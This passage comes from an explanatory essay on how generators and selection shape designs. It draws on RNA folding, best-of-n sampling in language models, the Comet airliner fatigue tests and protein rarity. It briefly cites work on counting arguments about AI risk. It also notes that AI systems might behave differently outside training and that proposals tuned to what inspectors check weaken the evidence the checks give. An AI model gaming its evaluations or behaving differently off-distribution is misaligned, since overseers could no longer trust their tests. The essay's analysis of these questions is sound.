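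T = ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ),

where N is the number of individuals, L is the length of the chain, μ is the chance that any one letter mutates in a generation, and φ is the fraction of mutations from the current shape that produce the new one. The product of the first three is the number of mutations per generation. Multiplying by φ gives the expected number of times per generation that the new shape appears.

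If each individual has a chain of 20 units, and each unit mutates with probability 1 in 10,000 per generation, a population of 100,000 has an average of 200 mutations per generation. If one mutation in a thousand produces the new shape, the median wait is about 3.5 generations. If one in a billion does, the median wait is about 3.5 million generations. The formula needs a different constant when nearly all individuals share one sequence, but the wait is still inversely proportional to φ, the fraction of mutations that produce the new shape.

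Schaper and Louis simulated this for chains of length 20, starting from one of the most common shapes. The population found the most frequent alternatives in about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, it had still missed more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could reach from the starting shape. By extrapolation, they estimated that finding them all would take more than 10^13 generations, so discovery times would span ten orders of magnitude.

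Another 2,580 shapes could not be reached from the starting shape by any single mutation, just as the hook could not be reached from the ring. Some of these 2,580 shapes were common in the space as a whole. A shape's share of all sequences was therefore only a rough guide to how often mutation would produce it from a given starting point. But the shares differ so widely that they still predict a good deal.

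A population can evolve a less fit shape instead of a fitter one if mutation produces the less fit shape sooner and more often. In a second simulation, with chains of length 12, Schaper and Louis gave a population two possible improvements on its current shape. Mutation produced the common improvement 6.7% of the time and the rare one 0.15% of the time, a ratio of about 45 to 1. No single mutation led from one improvement to the other.

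A new variant with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of taking over the population, because most new variants die out by chance while they are still few. If the rare shape has ten times the advantage of the common one, it is ten times as likely to take over each time it appears, but the common shape appears 45 times as often. By this rough calculation, the common shape takes over first about four times in five.

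In the simulations, the common shape was much more likely to take over even when the rare one was much fitter. When mutations were scarce, its lead could be larger than such a calculation predicts, because a population that stays on one sequence for a long time tends to produce the same neighbouring shapes repeatedly. Each run ended once either shape had taken over, so the simulations measured which shape took over first. With unlimited time and some route between the two, the fitter shape might still replace the common one. An earlier paper, *The Ascent of the Abundant*, suggested that evolution may favour abundant shapes that are not the best ones, and Schaper and Louis added an account of the timing.

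### Where selection leaves a mark

Viroids, small circular RNAs that infect plants, don't fit the pattern so well. According to Manrubia and colleagues, a typical shape for a circular RNA of 399 units has about 230 paired units and about 10^91 compatible sequences. The shape of a chrysanthemum viroid of that length has 280 paired units and only about 10^72 compatible sequences. Its compact fold seems to protect the viroid from breaking down, which would explain why selection favoured this shape over ones with far more sequences.

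Yet the generator may also explain part of the viroid's shape. Viroids tend to fold into rods, and Manrubia (2021), in *The simple emergence of complex molecular function*, notes that all circular RNAs of up to 20 units do so. She suggests that viroids could have begun as such small rods, which the cell's machinery happened to copy. If she is right, counting sequences would predict the rod but badly underestimate the number of pairs.

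Selection also has subtler effects on ordinary RNA. Ghaddar and Dingle trained a program to tell natural molecules from random ones using only the numbers of bonds, helices, loops, bulges and junctions. Given one of each, it would rate the natural molecule as more likely to be natural about 86% of the time at length 1,000 and 72% of the time at length 100. The program did equally well at length 1,000 when the random molecules were shuffled versions of natural ones, so the difference doesn't come from the proportions of the four letters. Predictions from a base rate can be nearly correct for each feature separately while their small errors add up to a recognisable difference.

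In most of these comparisons, researchers used the same program to predict how natural and random sequences fold, so its mistakes could make the two look more alike than they are. A related program correctly predicts about 73% of the standard bonds in known structures, and such programs usually can't predict pseudoknots, folds in which bonded regions interleave. Dingle and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2015 by examining 214 structures that other scientists had determined by experiment. In most of these, the number of stems was within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences.

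The natural data also have a weakness, because more than half of the length-55 entries in the 2015 comparison were stretches of genome that other programs had flagged as probably functional. The better evidence is that the agreement persisted in a smaller set of 213 molecules whose shape is known to matter.

Common shapes may also be fitter. They are more robust to mutation, which may itself be an advantage, and Ghaddar and Dingle accept that selection could favour the same shapes as the folding map does. In that case, the agreement would make the generator seem responsible for more of the result than it is. The two think selection is unlikely to have shaped the map, because the rules of folding come from physics and chemistry.

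### Why common designs tend to be simple

The same lopsidedness appears outside RNA. *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (2013) reports it in simple models of how protein chains fold and how proteins assemble into larger complexes. The review by Manrubia and colleagues also describes artificial examples, including self-copying computer programs and programmable electronic circuits. For the circuits, the instruction is the chip's configuration and the design is the function it computes. Some functions have many more configurations than others.

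There is a general reason to expect the common designs to be simple. Dingle and colleagues connect it with *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which uses the mathematics of *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language.

A monkey hitting random keys on a 30-key keyboard has a 1 in 30^100 chance of typing "ab" fifty times in its first 100 keystrokes. Suppose the keyboard is connected to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types as a program. If a 20-character program can print "ab" fifty times, the monkey has at least a 1 in 30^20 chance of producing the same text. Most 100-letter strings have no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints one of them must be about as long as the string itself, and the computer does little to raise the monkey's chance of producing it.

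Conversely, a common design has a short description if the map from instructions to designs also has one. Someone who knows the map can list the designs in order of frequency and give the most common ones the shortest code names, so a design with a share of 1 in 2^n needs a name of only about n bits. If a design takes 1,000 bits to describe even to someone who knows the map, its share can't be much more than 1 in 2^1000.

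This limits how common a complex design can be, but a simple design may still be rare. The argument is also weak if the map is complicated. For example, a machine that stores the blueprint of a cathedral could print it whichever key is pressed.

Many biological maps seem to be simple enough for the argument to apply. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cites strong evidence of a bias towards simplicity in RNA and in models of protein complexes and of the genes that control cell division in yeast. It suggests that this bias can explain why protein complexes are so often symmetrical. The paper itself studies the biologist Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are stick figures that a computer draws from nine whole numbers, and argues that bias in the supply of variants can outweigh selection there too.

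### Counting what the generator varies

The RNA studies are a counting argument that works. They use a feature's base rate among possible sequences as the probability that evolution produces it. This is roughly correct because the researchers counted sequences, which are what mutation alters. Under Huemer's rule, we should also spread our probability over sequences, because the sequence explains the shape. Biologists knew that mutation acts on sequences before they compared the shapes, so they did not need to choose the measure to fit the answer.

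Giving every sequence equal weight is still an assumption about the generator. Real mutation favours some changes over others, and genomes differ in how much G and C they contain. Dingle and colleagues tested the effect of G and C content in 2015 by sampling sequences with 30% and 70% G and C, and found that the effect on their results shrank as the sequences got longer. A stronger mutation bias, or one that favoured a particular shape, would require a different count.

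The lesson extends to molecules that people make on purpose. In one set of laboratory experiments, researchers began with random strands of RNA and selected them only for the ability to cut themselves. The hammerhead ribozyme, which is also found throughout nature, emerged repeatedly. It has three stems, close to the typical number for a random sequence of its length. Dingle and colleagues suspect that molecules with ten stems could also cut themselves but rarely arise for evolution to select. They didn't produce such a molecule, so this is a conjecture, but it would explain why the experiments kept producing the same shape.

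An engineer who wanted ten stems could instead choose the shape first and use a program to look for a sequence that folds into it. The search is computationally hard, and the available programs are often biased toward some sequences. But the engineer is no longer drawing sequences at random, so the rarity of ten-stemmed shapes among random sequences is a poor guide to what the engineer will make.

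## How selection changes the odds of a feature

A feature that is rare among a generator's candidates can still turn up in the product if an inspection, a market or a predator later eliminates nearly every design that lacks it. But selection may also leave the feature's odds unchanged. To predict the result, we need to know how often candidates with the feature survive selection and how often the others do.

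### Odds before and after a test

Suppose that builders take candidates from a generator one at a time and build the first that passes an inspection. Let P(F) be the share of candidates that have feature F, and P(pass | F) the chance that a candidate with F passes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(F | pass) = P(F) × P(pass | F) / P(pass)

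and, for designs without the feature,

P(not F | pass) = P(not F) × P(pass | not F) / P(pass).

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(pass), the share of all candidates that pass, and leaves

odds of F in the selected design = odds of F among the candidates × P(pass | F) / P(pass | not F).

The odds of a feature are the probability that a design has it divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1/4 means odds of 1 to 3. Selection multiplies these odds by the *selection ratio*, which is the probability that a design with the feature is selected divided by the probability that a design without it is selected. If the ratio is 1, the odds are the same after selection as they were among the designs the generator produced.

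Now suppose that one candidate in a million is safe, and that safe designs pass inspection 90% of the time. A strict inspection passes one unsafe design in 10^8, and a lax one passes one in 1,000. Out of 100 million candidates, we should expect roughly these numbers:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Pass the strict inspection | 90 | 1 |
| Pass the lax inspection | 90 | 100,000 |

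The odds that the selected design is safe are about 90 to 1 after the strict inspection but about 9 to 10,000 after the lax one, even though the lax inspection rejects 99.9% of unsafe designs.

The base rate still affects the odds after selection, as long as we take it from the candidates the generator produces. The same inspection can therefore justify confidence in one factory and almost none in another. If half the candidates were safe, as they might be when engineers start from proven drawings, the lax inspection would give odds of 900 to 1.

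A drawback of the strict inspection is that it passes only 91 candidates in 100 million, so the builders will have to examine about 1.1 million on average to find one that passes. If they can examine only 10,000, they have less than a 1% chance of finding one. If they find none, they will have to improve the generator, give up, or relax the inspection, which would bring back the poor odds.

The inspectors could instead repeat the lax inspection, which has a selection ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply, and three inspections raise the odds of safety to about 729 to 1. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that one unsafe design in 10,000 has a flaw that this kind of inspection never detects. Those designs pass as often as safe ones do, so however many times the inspectors repeat the inspection, the combined ratio can't exceed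 10,000 and the odds of safety can't exceed 1 in 100. Raising the odds further would require a different kind of inspection.

The selection ratio also depends on which designs the generator proposes, because P(pass | not F) is an average over the unsafe ones. If engineers learn what the inspectors look for and adjust their proposals to match, a larger share of the unsafe designs will pass, and the ratio will fall even though the inspection hasn't changed.

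### Selection in bits

Bits are often a convenient measure of selection. A step that keeps half the candidates supplies one bit, a step that keeps a quarter supplies two, and a step that keeps one in a million supplies about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

The number of bits of selection limits how much more probable a feature can become. Suppose a step keeps a share s of all candidates. Even if it keeps every candidate with feature F, the share of kept candidates that have F is P(F)/s. With k bits of selection, s is 2^-k, so selection can make a feature at most 2^k times as probable as it was.

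The lax inspection keeps about one candidate in 1,000, which is 10 bits of selection. It can therefore raise the probability of safety from one in a million to one in 1,000 at best, and it reaches about 9 in 10,000. Almost all the candidates it rejects are unsafe, but it still keeps too many unsafe ones.

If each of an aircraft's 100 windows is randomly open or closed, picking out the one setting that seals the cabin would take 100 bits of selection. A billion inspectors who each examined a billion aircraft would supply about 60 bits. They couldn't realistically get a sealed cabin by inspecting random ones, but they could by cumulative selection, which means keeping the partly closed cabins and making further changes to them.

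### Picking the best of n

Builders often make n prototypes and keep the one with the highest score instead of setting a pass mark. Engineers do the same with language models. One model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the top answer.

To see how far this moves the outcome, label each possible candidate with u, the share of the generator's output that it beats. A single draw is equally likely to have any u from 0 to 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. Picking the best therefore makes a candidate at position u

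n × u^(n−1)

times as likely as it was. With n = 10, a candidate at the very top becomes ten times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about a fiftieth as likely.

The usual measure of the total shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the designs that selection delivers, of the logarithm of that factor. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

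log n − (n − 1)/n

in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence and not always its exact value. Ties are one reason. If a generator only ever produces two designs, each half the time, picking the better one supplies at most one bit, while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

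The table shows the bound, along with the chance of getting a one-in-a-million feature when the score always ranks candidates with that feature first.

| n | Bound on the shift, in bits | Chance of the rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 63% |

Each doubling of n adds roughly one more bit, so the method soon needs many samples. According to the same paper, choosing among short blocks of text as an answer is generated, rather than among whole answers, generally achieves a similar trade-off with a tenth as many samples.

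The bound limits the size of the shift but does not determine its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that picking the best of n raises the average score. Whether it raises the probability of F depends on how F relates to the score. If the two are unrelated, a feature with a one-in-a-million probability keeps that probability even when n is a million.

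If a feature conflicts with what the builders select for, more selection makes the feature less likely. Suppose that half of a factory's candidate cabins have thick skins, half have thin skins that make them lighter, and the builders keep the lightest of ten. They will end up with a thick skin only if all ten candidates have one, which happens one time in 1,024, even though nobody set out to remove thick skins.

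### By-products of selection

Another hypothetical factory has 1,000 candidate cabins, of which 100 have thick skins. All the thick-skinned cabins pass a pressure test, and the rest fail. Thick sheet usually arrives from the supplier with a blue primer, so 80 of the 100 thick-skinned cabins are blue, compared with 90 of the 900 thin-skinned ones. In each group, 30% of the cabins have striped seats.

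Blue cabins make up 17% of all cabins before the pressure test and 80% of those that pass. The test doesn't respond to colour, so respraying a cabin wouldn't change its result. It selects directly for thick skin, and blue cabins are more likely to have thick skin. Striped seats are neither selected directly nor correlated with thick skin, so the share of cabins that have them stays at 30%.

Colour and seat fabric are both *untested features*, meaning that they make no difference to whether a candidate passes. The cabins that pass are simply the thick-skinned ones, so an untested feature is as common among them as it is among thick-skinned candidates generally. In symbols, if passing depends only on a property T, then for any untested feature U

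P(U | pass) = P(U | T).

Striped seats are as common among the candidates that pass as among all candidates, but blueness is nearly five times as common among those that pass. So even when nobody selects for a feature, its probability is its share among the candidates that pass, weighted by how often the generator proposes each one. This can differ from its share of the whole design space.

This kind of prediction holds only as long as the correlation does. If the supplier switches to green primer, most of the next cabins to pass will be green, even though neither the test nor the strength of the cabins has changed.

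*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) contains the best-known discussion of such by-products. The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome built on rounded arches has spandrels, and artists made use of the four at St Mark's. Each holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below who pours water from a pitcher and represents a biblical river. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architects had shaped the building around them, but the spandrels came first.

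Spandrels are an extreme case of a correlated feature. They may be rare among all possible buildings, but every building with a dome on rounded arches has them. Someone who knew only that the builders wanted such a dome could have predicted the spandrels with certainty.

The evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin thought that their colleagues made the visitor's mistake about animals. A museum sign in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* might have used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that the animal used its front legs for something. But its ancestors had longer ones, and the legs probably shrank as a side effect of growth patterns that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test that idea by comparing how the parts of related animals change in proportion.

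*Fodor's Folly* (2007), a commentary on a later critic of natural selection, objects that living things have relatively few spandrels because selection weeds out wasteful frills. It argues that even a neutral by-product has its neutrality tested again in every generation. This is right insofar as selection does test a wasteful by-product, whose selection ratio is below 1. But selection can remove the by-product and keep the benefit only if the generator sometimes produces the benefit without the by-product. For example, an architect in Venice could not have designed a dome on rounded arches without also creating the spaces between the arches.

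When two features are correlated, it can be hard to tell afterwards which one selection acted on. Gould and Lewontin describe a similar difficulty in an experiment by the biologist David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males were less aggressive each time. Barash inferred that males guard most fiercely against rivals when their paternity is still at stake. But the males might instead have learned to recognise the dummy. Their familiarity with it increased as breeding progressed, so the results fit both explanations. Gould and Lewontin proposed separating the two by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

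### Flies and black dots

The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this difficulty into an argument against the theory of natural selection. A frog snaps at flies, and around its pond a small black dot in the air is usually a fly. The frog could be aiming at flies or at black dots, and it would catch the same number of flies either way. Fodor argued that natural selection therefore could not have favoured one aim over the other.

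Suppose that some frogs respond only to flies and others to any black dot. If every black dot in the pond is a fly, the selection ratio in the odds formula is exactly 1, so Fodor was right that selection doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of frog in this case. Their proportions then depend on how often mutation produces each kind, and frogs that respond to any dot may be far more common because a dot detector is easier to build.

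In a real pond, though, some of the dots are bits of grit, and a frog that snaps at them wastes effort. Suppose this gives the fly-snappers a selection ratio of 1.001 per generation. After 10,000 generations, the ratios multiply to about 22,000, which would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 22 to 1 (ignoring chance and new mutations). If the finer detector takes more energy to grow than it saves by preventing wasted snaps, the ratio is below 1 and the dot-snappers win. So selection can favor one over the other to the extent that the grit makes their results differ.

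*Darwin and Disjunction*, a published reply to Fodor, argues that a state of an animal counts as the solution to a problem of selection only under some descriptions. Theories of foraging need such descriptions to generalise. This is plausible, because frogs are fed by flies, not by dots as such. It gives biologists a reason to say that the frog's mechanism is for catching flies, but it doesn't tell them what the frog will do when somebody flicks a black pellet past it.

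Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, instead followed the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that the frog has a perfectly definite inner aim for selection to get right or wrong. They argued that evolution only has to produce animals that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet, and that such an animal is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

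For someone who wants to predict behaviour, this is mostly a good answer. Whether a frog snaps at flies or at dots matters only when it meets a dot that isn't a fly, such as a pellet, and a frog that never meets one will never reveal the difference. The prediction therefore depends on whether the frog is likely to meet the same situations in which its ancestors were selected. If the pond fills with black seeds one summer, fly-snappers and dot-snappers will behave differently. Past selection favoured neither (the selection ratio between them was 1), so the count of what mutation supplies becomes relevant again. The same condition matters for AI systems that might behave differently outside training.

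### The Comet's fatigue tests

Engineers sometimes test thousands of times for a feature they want and still learn little about the product, because the object they test differs from the ones they sell. This happened with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, which entered service in May 1952.

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. Its cabin had to hold a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than was usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a proof test at one and a third times the working pressure. De Havilland tested the cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this test would never fail in service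 from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads.

By the middle of 1953, specialists had begun to doubt that belief, so de Havilland took the front section of cabin from the earlier tests and pressurised it another 16,000 times. By September the section had withstood 18,000 pressurisations in all. It then cracked at the corner of a window, but the margin seemed ample because the company was aiming for a life of about 10,000 flights and no Comet had yet made many more than 800.

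On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Fire was the leading suspected cause, and the airline withdrew its fleet and made many modifications. De Havilland's designers still thought that the 18,000 pressurisations removed any doubt about fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed in March, and on 8 April a second Comet crashed near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

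The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a third Comet, which had made 1,230 flights, into a tank of water and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate more flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Wreckage from the sea near Elba also showed fatigue at the corner of a window. According to Hansard (1955), the minister responsible told Parliament that the court had established fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash but could give no positive answer for Naples, for lack of wreckage.

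Normal variation between specimens could explain part of why the test section lasted so much longer. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's inquiry heard that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more. If the test section had been the strongest in a ninefold range, the weakest cabin would have failed at about 2,000 flights. But the actual gap was twentyfold, 18,000 flights against 900, so the variation would have to be more than twice as large to explain all of it.

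The inquiry's main explanation was the earlier overpressure. At the working pressure, the stress at the window corners was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, in a metal that broke at about 65,000. Doubling the pressure would have doubled the stress and torn the skin if the metal at the corners had not stretched permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back. From then on, the stretched metal carried less of the load at each pressurisation, so cracks grew more slowly. The test section had been through two loadings at twice the working pressure and nearly twenty others above the working pressure. The Comet in the tank had never exceeded one and a third times the working pressure.

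The inquiry called this "at any rate a partial explanation", because nobody could prove it directly. The test section also had fewer windows than a complete cabin, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end, close to the windows that mattered. The inquiry couldn't say whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, attributes the section's long life largely to the overpressure, with fewer reservations.

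Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cabin design with an adequate life would survive the fatigue test half the time, and a design with a short life only once in 1,000 times. The selection ratio is 500, so passing the test is excellent evidence of an adequate life. Now suppose the overpressure raises these chances to 80% and 40%. The ratio drops to 2, and passing hardly distinguishes a good design from a bad one. De Havilland couldn't have solved this problem by pressurising the same specimen more times, because the overpressure had strengthened its cabin, and passengers would fly in cabins without that strengthening.

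De Havilland's caution about another danger had therefore weakened its evidence about fatigue. Its fatigue specimen would have been more like the fleet if the company had stopped at the proof pressure the rules required. One of its engineers, R. H. T. Harper, knew that the earlier loading might have prolonged the specimen's life, but he thought the margin was large enough to cover this. The inquiry found his judgment reasonable, given what anyone knew at the time.

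One way to make the test specimen match the fleet again was to overpressure every new cabin deliberately. The inquiry noted that people had suggested this, but warned of the dangers. Regulators changed the specimen instead. According to the FAA, British requirements from July 1956 called for fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

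## How search reaches designs that are rare in the space

Nobody could find a sealed cabin by inspecting cabins at random, but a fitter who closes one window at a time can seal one in at most 100 steps. Opponents of evolution overlook this difference between random sampling and step-by-step search when they make a counting argument that is older than the one about AI.

Their argument is often about proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Living things use 20 main kinds of amino acid, and the order of the amino acids in a chain determines how it folds and what it does. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* notes that one molecule of each would take up more room than the known universe. They argue that because only a tiny share of these sequences do anything useful, no blind process could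 have found one.

*Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), an article on the blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes two advocates of intelligent design, the view that a designer made living things. Stephen Meyer cited the biologist Douglas Axe's estimate that one protein sequence in 10^77 performs a given function, and gave the same figure as the probability of finding such a sequence. William Dembski, in a report for the Dover trial over teaching intelligent design in a Pennsylvania school district, wrote that such rarity put functional proteins "unequivocally beyond Darwinian explanation".

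Meyer infers the probability of finding a feature from the share of possible designs that have it. This assumes, without saying so, that every candidate is an independent draw from the whole space. If that were true, n tries would have at most an n × p chance of finding a feature with base rate p. Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, estimates that about 10^38 distinct gene variants could have existed in the Earth's history. With that many tries and a base rate of 1 in 10^77, the chance of success would be at most 1 in 10^39.

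But an organism's genes are copies of its parents' genes with a few changes, and its parents lived long enough to reproduce. So nearly all the sequences evolution tries are close to ones that already work. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the creationist calculation to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

### Dawkins's phrase

In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins imagined a monkey trying to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. The phrase has 28 characters, so it is one of 27^28 possible strings, about 10^40, and a monkey typing at random would almost certainly never produce it. Dawkins wrote a program that started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase, and repeated the process. One run reached the phrase in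 43 generations.

A slightly simpler program shows why. In each generation, it makes 100 copies of the parent string, replaces one random character in each copy with a random one, and keeps the parent unless a copy is better. If k characters are still wrong, a copy has a k/28 chance of changing one of them and then a 1/27 chance of getting it right. Early on, almost every generation gains a correct character, while the last character takes about eight generations. The whole search takes a little under 50 generations on average, or fewer than 5,000 strings.

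The program compares each copy with a phrase that Dawkins chose, and evolution has no such phrase. Dawkins himself called the example misleading in this respect, because natural selection responds only to survival and reproduction in the short term. The program therefore doesn't show that evolution can produce proteins, but it does show that we can't work out the length of a search from the number of possibilities alone, since the phrase is equally rare whether the monkey or the program is looking for it.

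The program's score also rises as soon as any character is correct, which matters more than the fixed target. Suppose instead that the score counts only complete blocks of correct characters. At each try, the program replaces one block with random characters and keeps the change only if the whole block is now correct.

| Characters that must be right together | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
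| 1 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10 million |
| 14 | 3 × 10^20 |
| 28 | 10^40 |

In every row, the target phrase is fixed in advance and is one string in 10^40. In the last row, knowing the target doesn't help, because the program gets no sign that it is close. To apply this to proteins, we would need to know how much of a protein has to be right before any of it is useful.

### How rare working proteins are

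Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 × 10^12 chains of 80 random amino acids and attached each one to the RNA that encoded it, so that they could copy the ones they selected. They then selected chains that bound to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Their sample covered only about one in 10^91 of the possible chains, but it yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein.

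*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem 2001) reports an estimate that about one random protein chain in 10^11 has a given activity. Brem added that the proteins from the first rounds seemed to use the attached RNA to hold the ATP, so 10^11 chains might not yield one that works on its own. Szostak, one of the researchers who made the estimate, later told the magazine of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (*Close to a miracle*) that "getting function from randomness is hard." But one in 10^11 is common by biological standards. A thousand litres of pond water contain about 10^12 bacteria, and if each produced one new random chain, we should expect about ten successes.

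Axe started from an enzyme that already worked, beta-lactamase. It breaks down antibiotics such as ampicillin, so bacteria with a working copy survive on a dish that contains the drug. He used a version that barely worked and chose four clusters of ten positions within a section of 153 amino acids. In each cluster he substituted random amino acids, roughly preserving the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones, and counted the surviving bacteria.

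In two clusters about 3 in 10,000 of the substitutions worked, and in the third about 1 in 100,000. None worked in the fourth, which put its share below about 2 in 100,000. Using that limit for the fourth, the geometric mean of the four shares is about 1 in 15,000, equivalent to a 38% chance of each position being acceptable. Raising 0.38 to the power of 153 gives 1 in 10^64. Axe then allowed for how many sequences have a suitable pattern and for other folds that might do the same job, and concluded that the share of sequences with a given function may be as low as 1 in 10^77.

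The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^66, partly because they concern different tasks. Sticking to a molecule is much less demanding than holding chemical groups in the right positions to break it apart. Miller points out that no random library has ever produced an enzyme with such tight requirements. Length also matters, since at Axe's 38% per position, a chain of 80 amino acids would work one time in 10^34 instead of one in 10^64.

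Keefe and Szostak counted any chain that bound ATP, whatever its shape, while Axe tested variants of one sequence and extrapolated to all the others. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* objects that he chose a version unusually sensitive to mutation, so his result is a poor guide to normal enzymes. Axe chose it because he wanted to know what minimal function requires, and a robust enzyme can absorb changes that would ruin a weak one. Miller argues that Axe more likely overestimated the share of sequences that work, because sequences close to a natural protein tolerate changes better than those further off.

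Extrapolation greatly magnifies any such error. If each position had a 50% chance of being acceptable instead of 38%, the estimate would change from 1 in 10^64 to 1 in 10^46. Studies that start from natural proteins also disagree. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* reports that one gave 1 in 10^24 for an enzyme of 93 amino acids and another gave about 1 in 10^63 for a protein of 92. None of these exponents is very reliable, but the estimates would have to be wrong by a huge factor for demanding enzymes to be common among random chains.

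### One change at a time

Even if Axe's figure is right, evolution can reach a rare enzyme if there is a path to it through sequences that also work. In experiments that Miller analyses, beta-lactamase tolerated about a third of further amino acid changes once earlier mutations had used up its spare stability. If that share held throughout, an enzyme with 100 random changes made at once would have about a 1 in 5 × 10^47 chance of working. Making the changes one at a time, and undoing each one that failed, would take about 300 tries to reach 100 working changes.

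This calculation describes how an enzyme can change while keeping its function, which is easier than gaining a new one. It also assumes the path never reaches a dead end. But Miller, who works at the Biologic Institute, as Axe did, accepts the general point even though he thinks working proteins are extremely rare. He writes that new proteins with demanding functions often need natural selection to keep them on a continuous path of working sequences, and that evolution then has to explore only "a minute fraction" of the space.

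A more careful form of the argument against evolution allows for such paths. Gauger, quoted in the forum discussion *Folds vs. Functions*, claims that evolution can't explain the present variety of proteins unless working sequences are very common or close enough together to be reached from one another. This condition is much more reasonable than an argument from counting alone, and biologists can investigate it. Beta-lactamases, for example, have relatives with a different function, the DD-peptidases. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, according to Gyges. These cases show that some working sequences lie close together, but not that every protein family connects to every other.

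In *directed evolution*, chemists deliberately search by small steps. They mutate a protein, keep the variants that do best and mutate those again. After eight rounds of selection, which mostly multiplied chains already in the library, 6.2% of Keefe and Szostak's library bound ATP. They then added mutations, and after more selection the share rose to 34%. The best protein bound ATP at least a thousand times more strongly than it bound other nucleotides, the class of molecules that includes ATP. It was less selective against ATP with parts removed, which it bound 2 to 600 times more weakly than intact ATP. One improved binder was too insoluble to study properly. In *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability*, Chaput and Szostak evolved this family of proteins further to make it more stable.

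### Proteins designed by computer

A computer can do much of the search before anyone makes a protein. Some programs design *binders*, proteins that stick to a chosen target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that earlier methods generally had success rates below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target. For each target in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, the researchers generated about 2 million designs and tested about 20,000 in the laboratory.

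*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a newer program, BindCraft. The program starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structures, to predict how the chain would fit against the target. It then works out which changes would raise the network's confidence score for the fit, and repeats the process. Other programs refine and check the result. BindCraft's developers report success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

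BindCraft works towards a high score much as Dawkins's program did, but nobody gives it the sequence to find. Researchers choose a protein, and the program searches for something that binds to it. The score comes from a network trained on known proteins, so it is useful only as far as the patterns the network learned apply to new ones.

Other results suggest that BindCraft's highest figures are not typical. ByteDance reports that, on five of six targets, 20–73% of designs by its program *PXDesign* (2025) bound strongly. In a dataset that Anthropic used to compare ways of filtering designs, about 11% worked (391 of 3,532). The 66% success rate in *BoltzGen* is the share of targets for which at least one design bound strongly. *BoltzGen* tested up to 15 designs against each of nine new targets and found a strong binder for about six. If the targets were equally difficult and each had 15 designs,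 a 7% success rate per design would give the same result.

*Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports an independent test of BindCraft on peptides, short chains it was not built to design. The program produced binders for MDM2, a cancer-related protein, and for one site on WDR5, but the researchers detected no binding for designs targeting the pair PD-1 and PD-L1.

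All these rates count only the candidates that the software passed on to the laboratory, so they don't measure the share of possible chains that bind a given target. That share stayed the same when the new programs appeared, but the programs changed the search, and laboratory success rose from below 1% to around 10% or more.

### No free lunch

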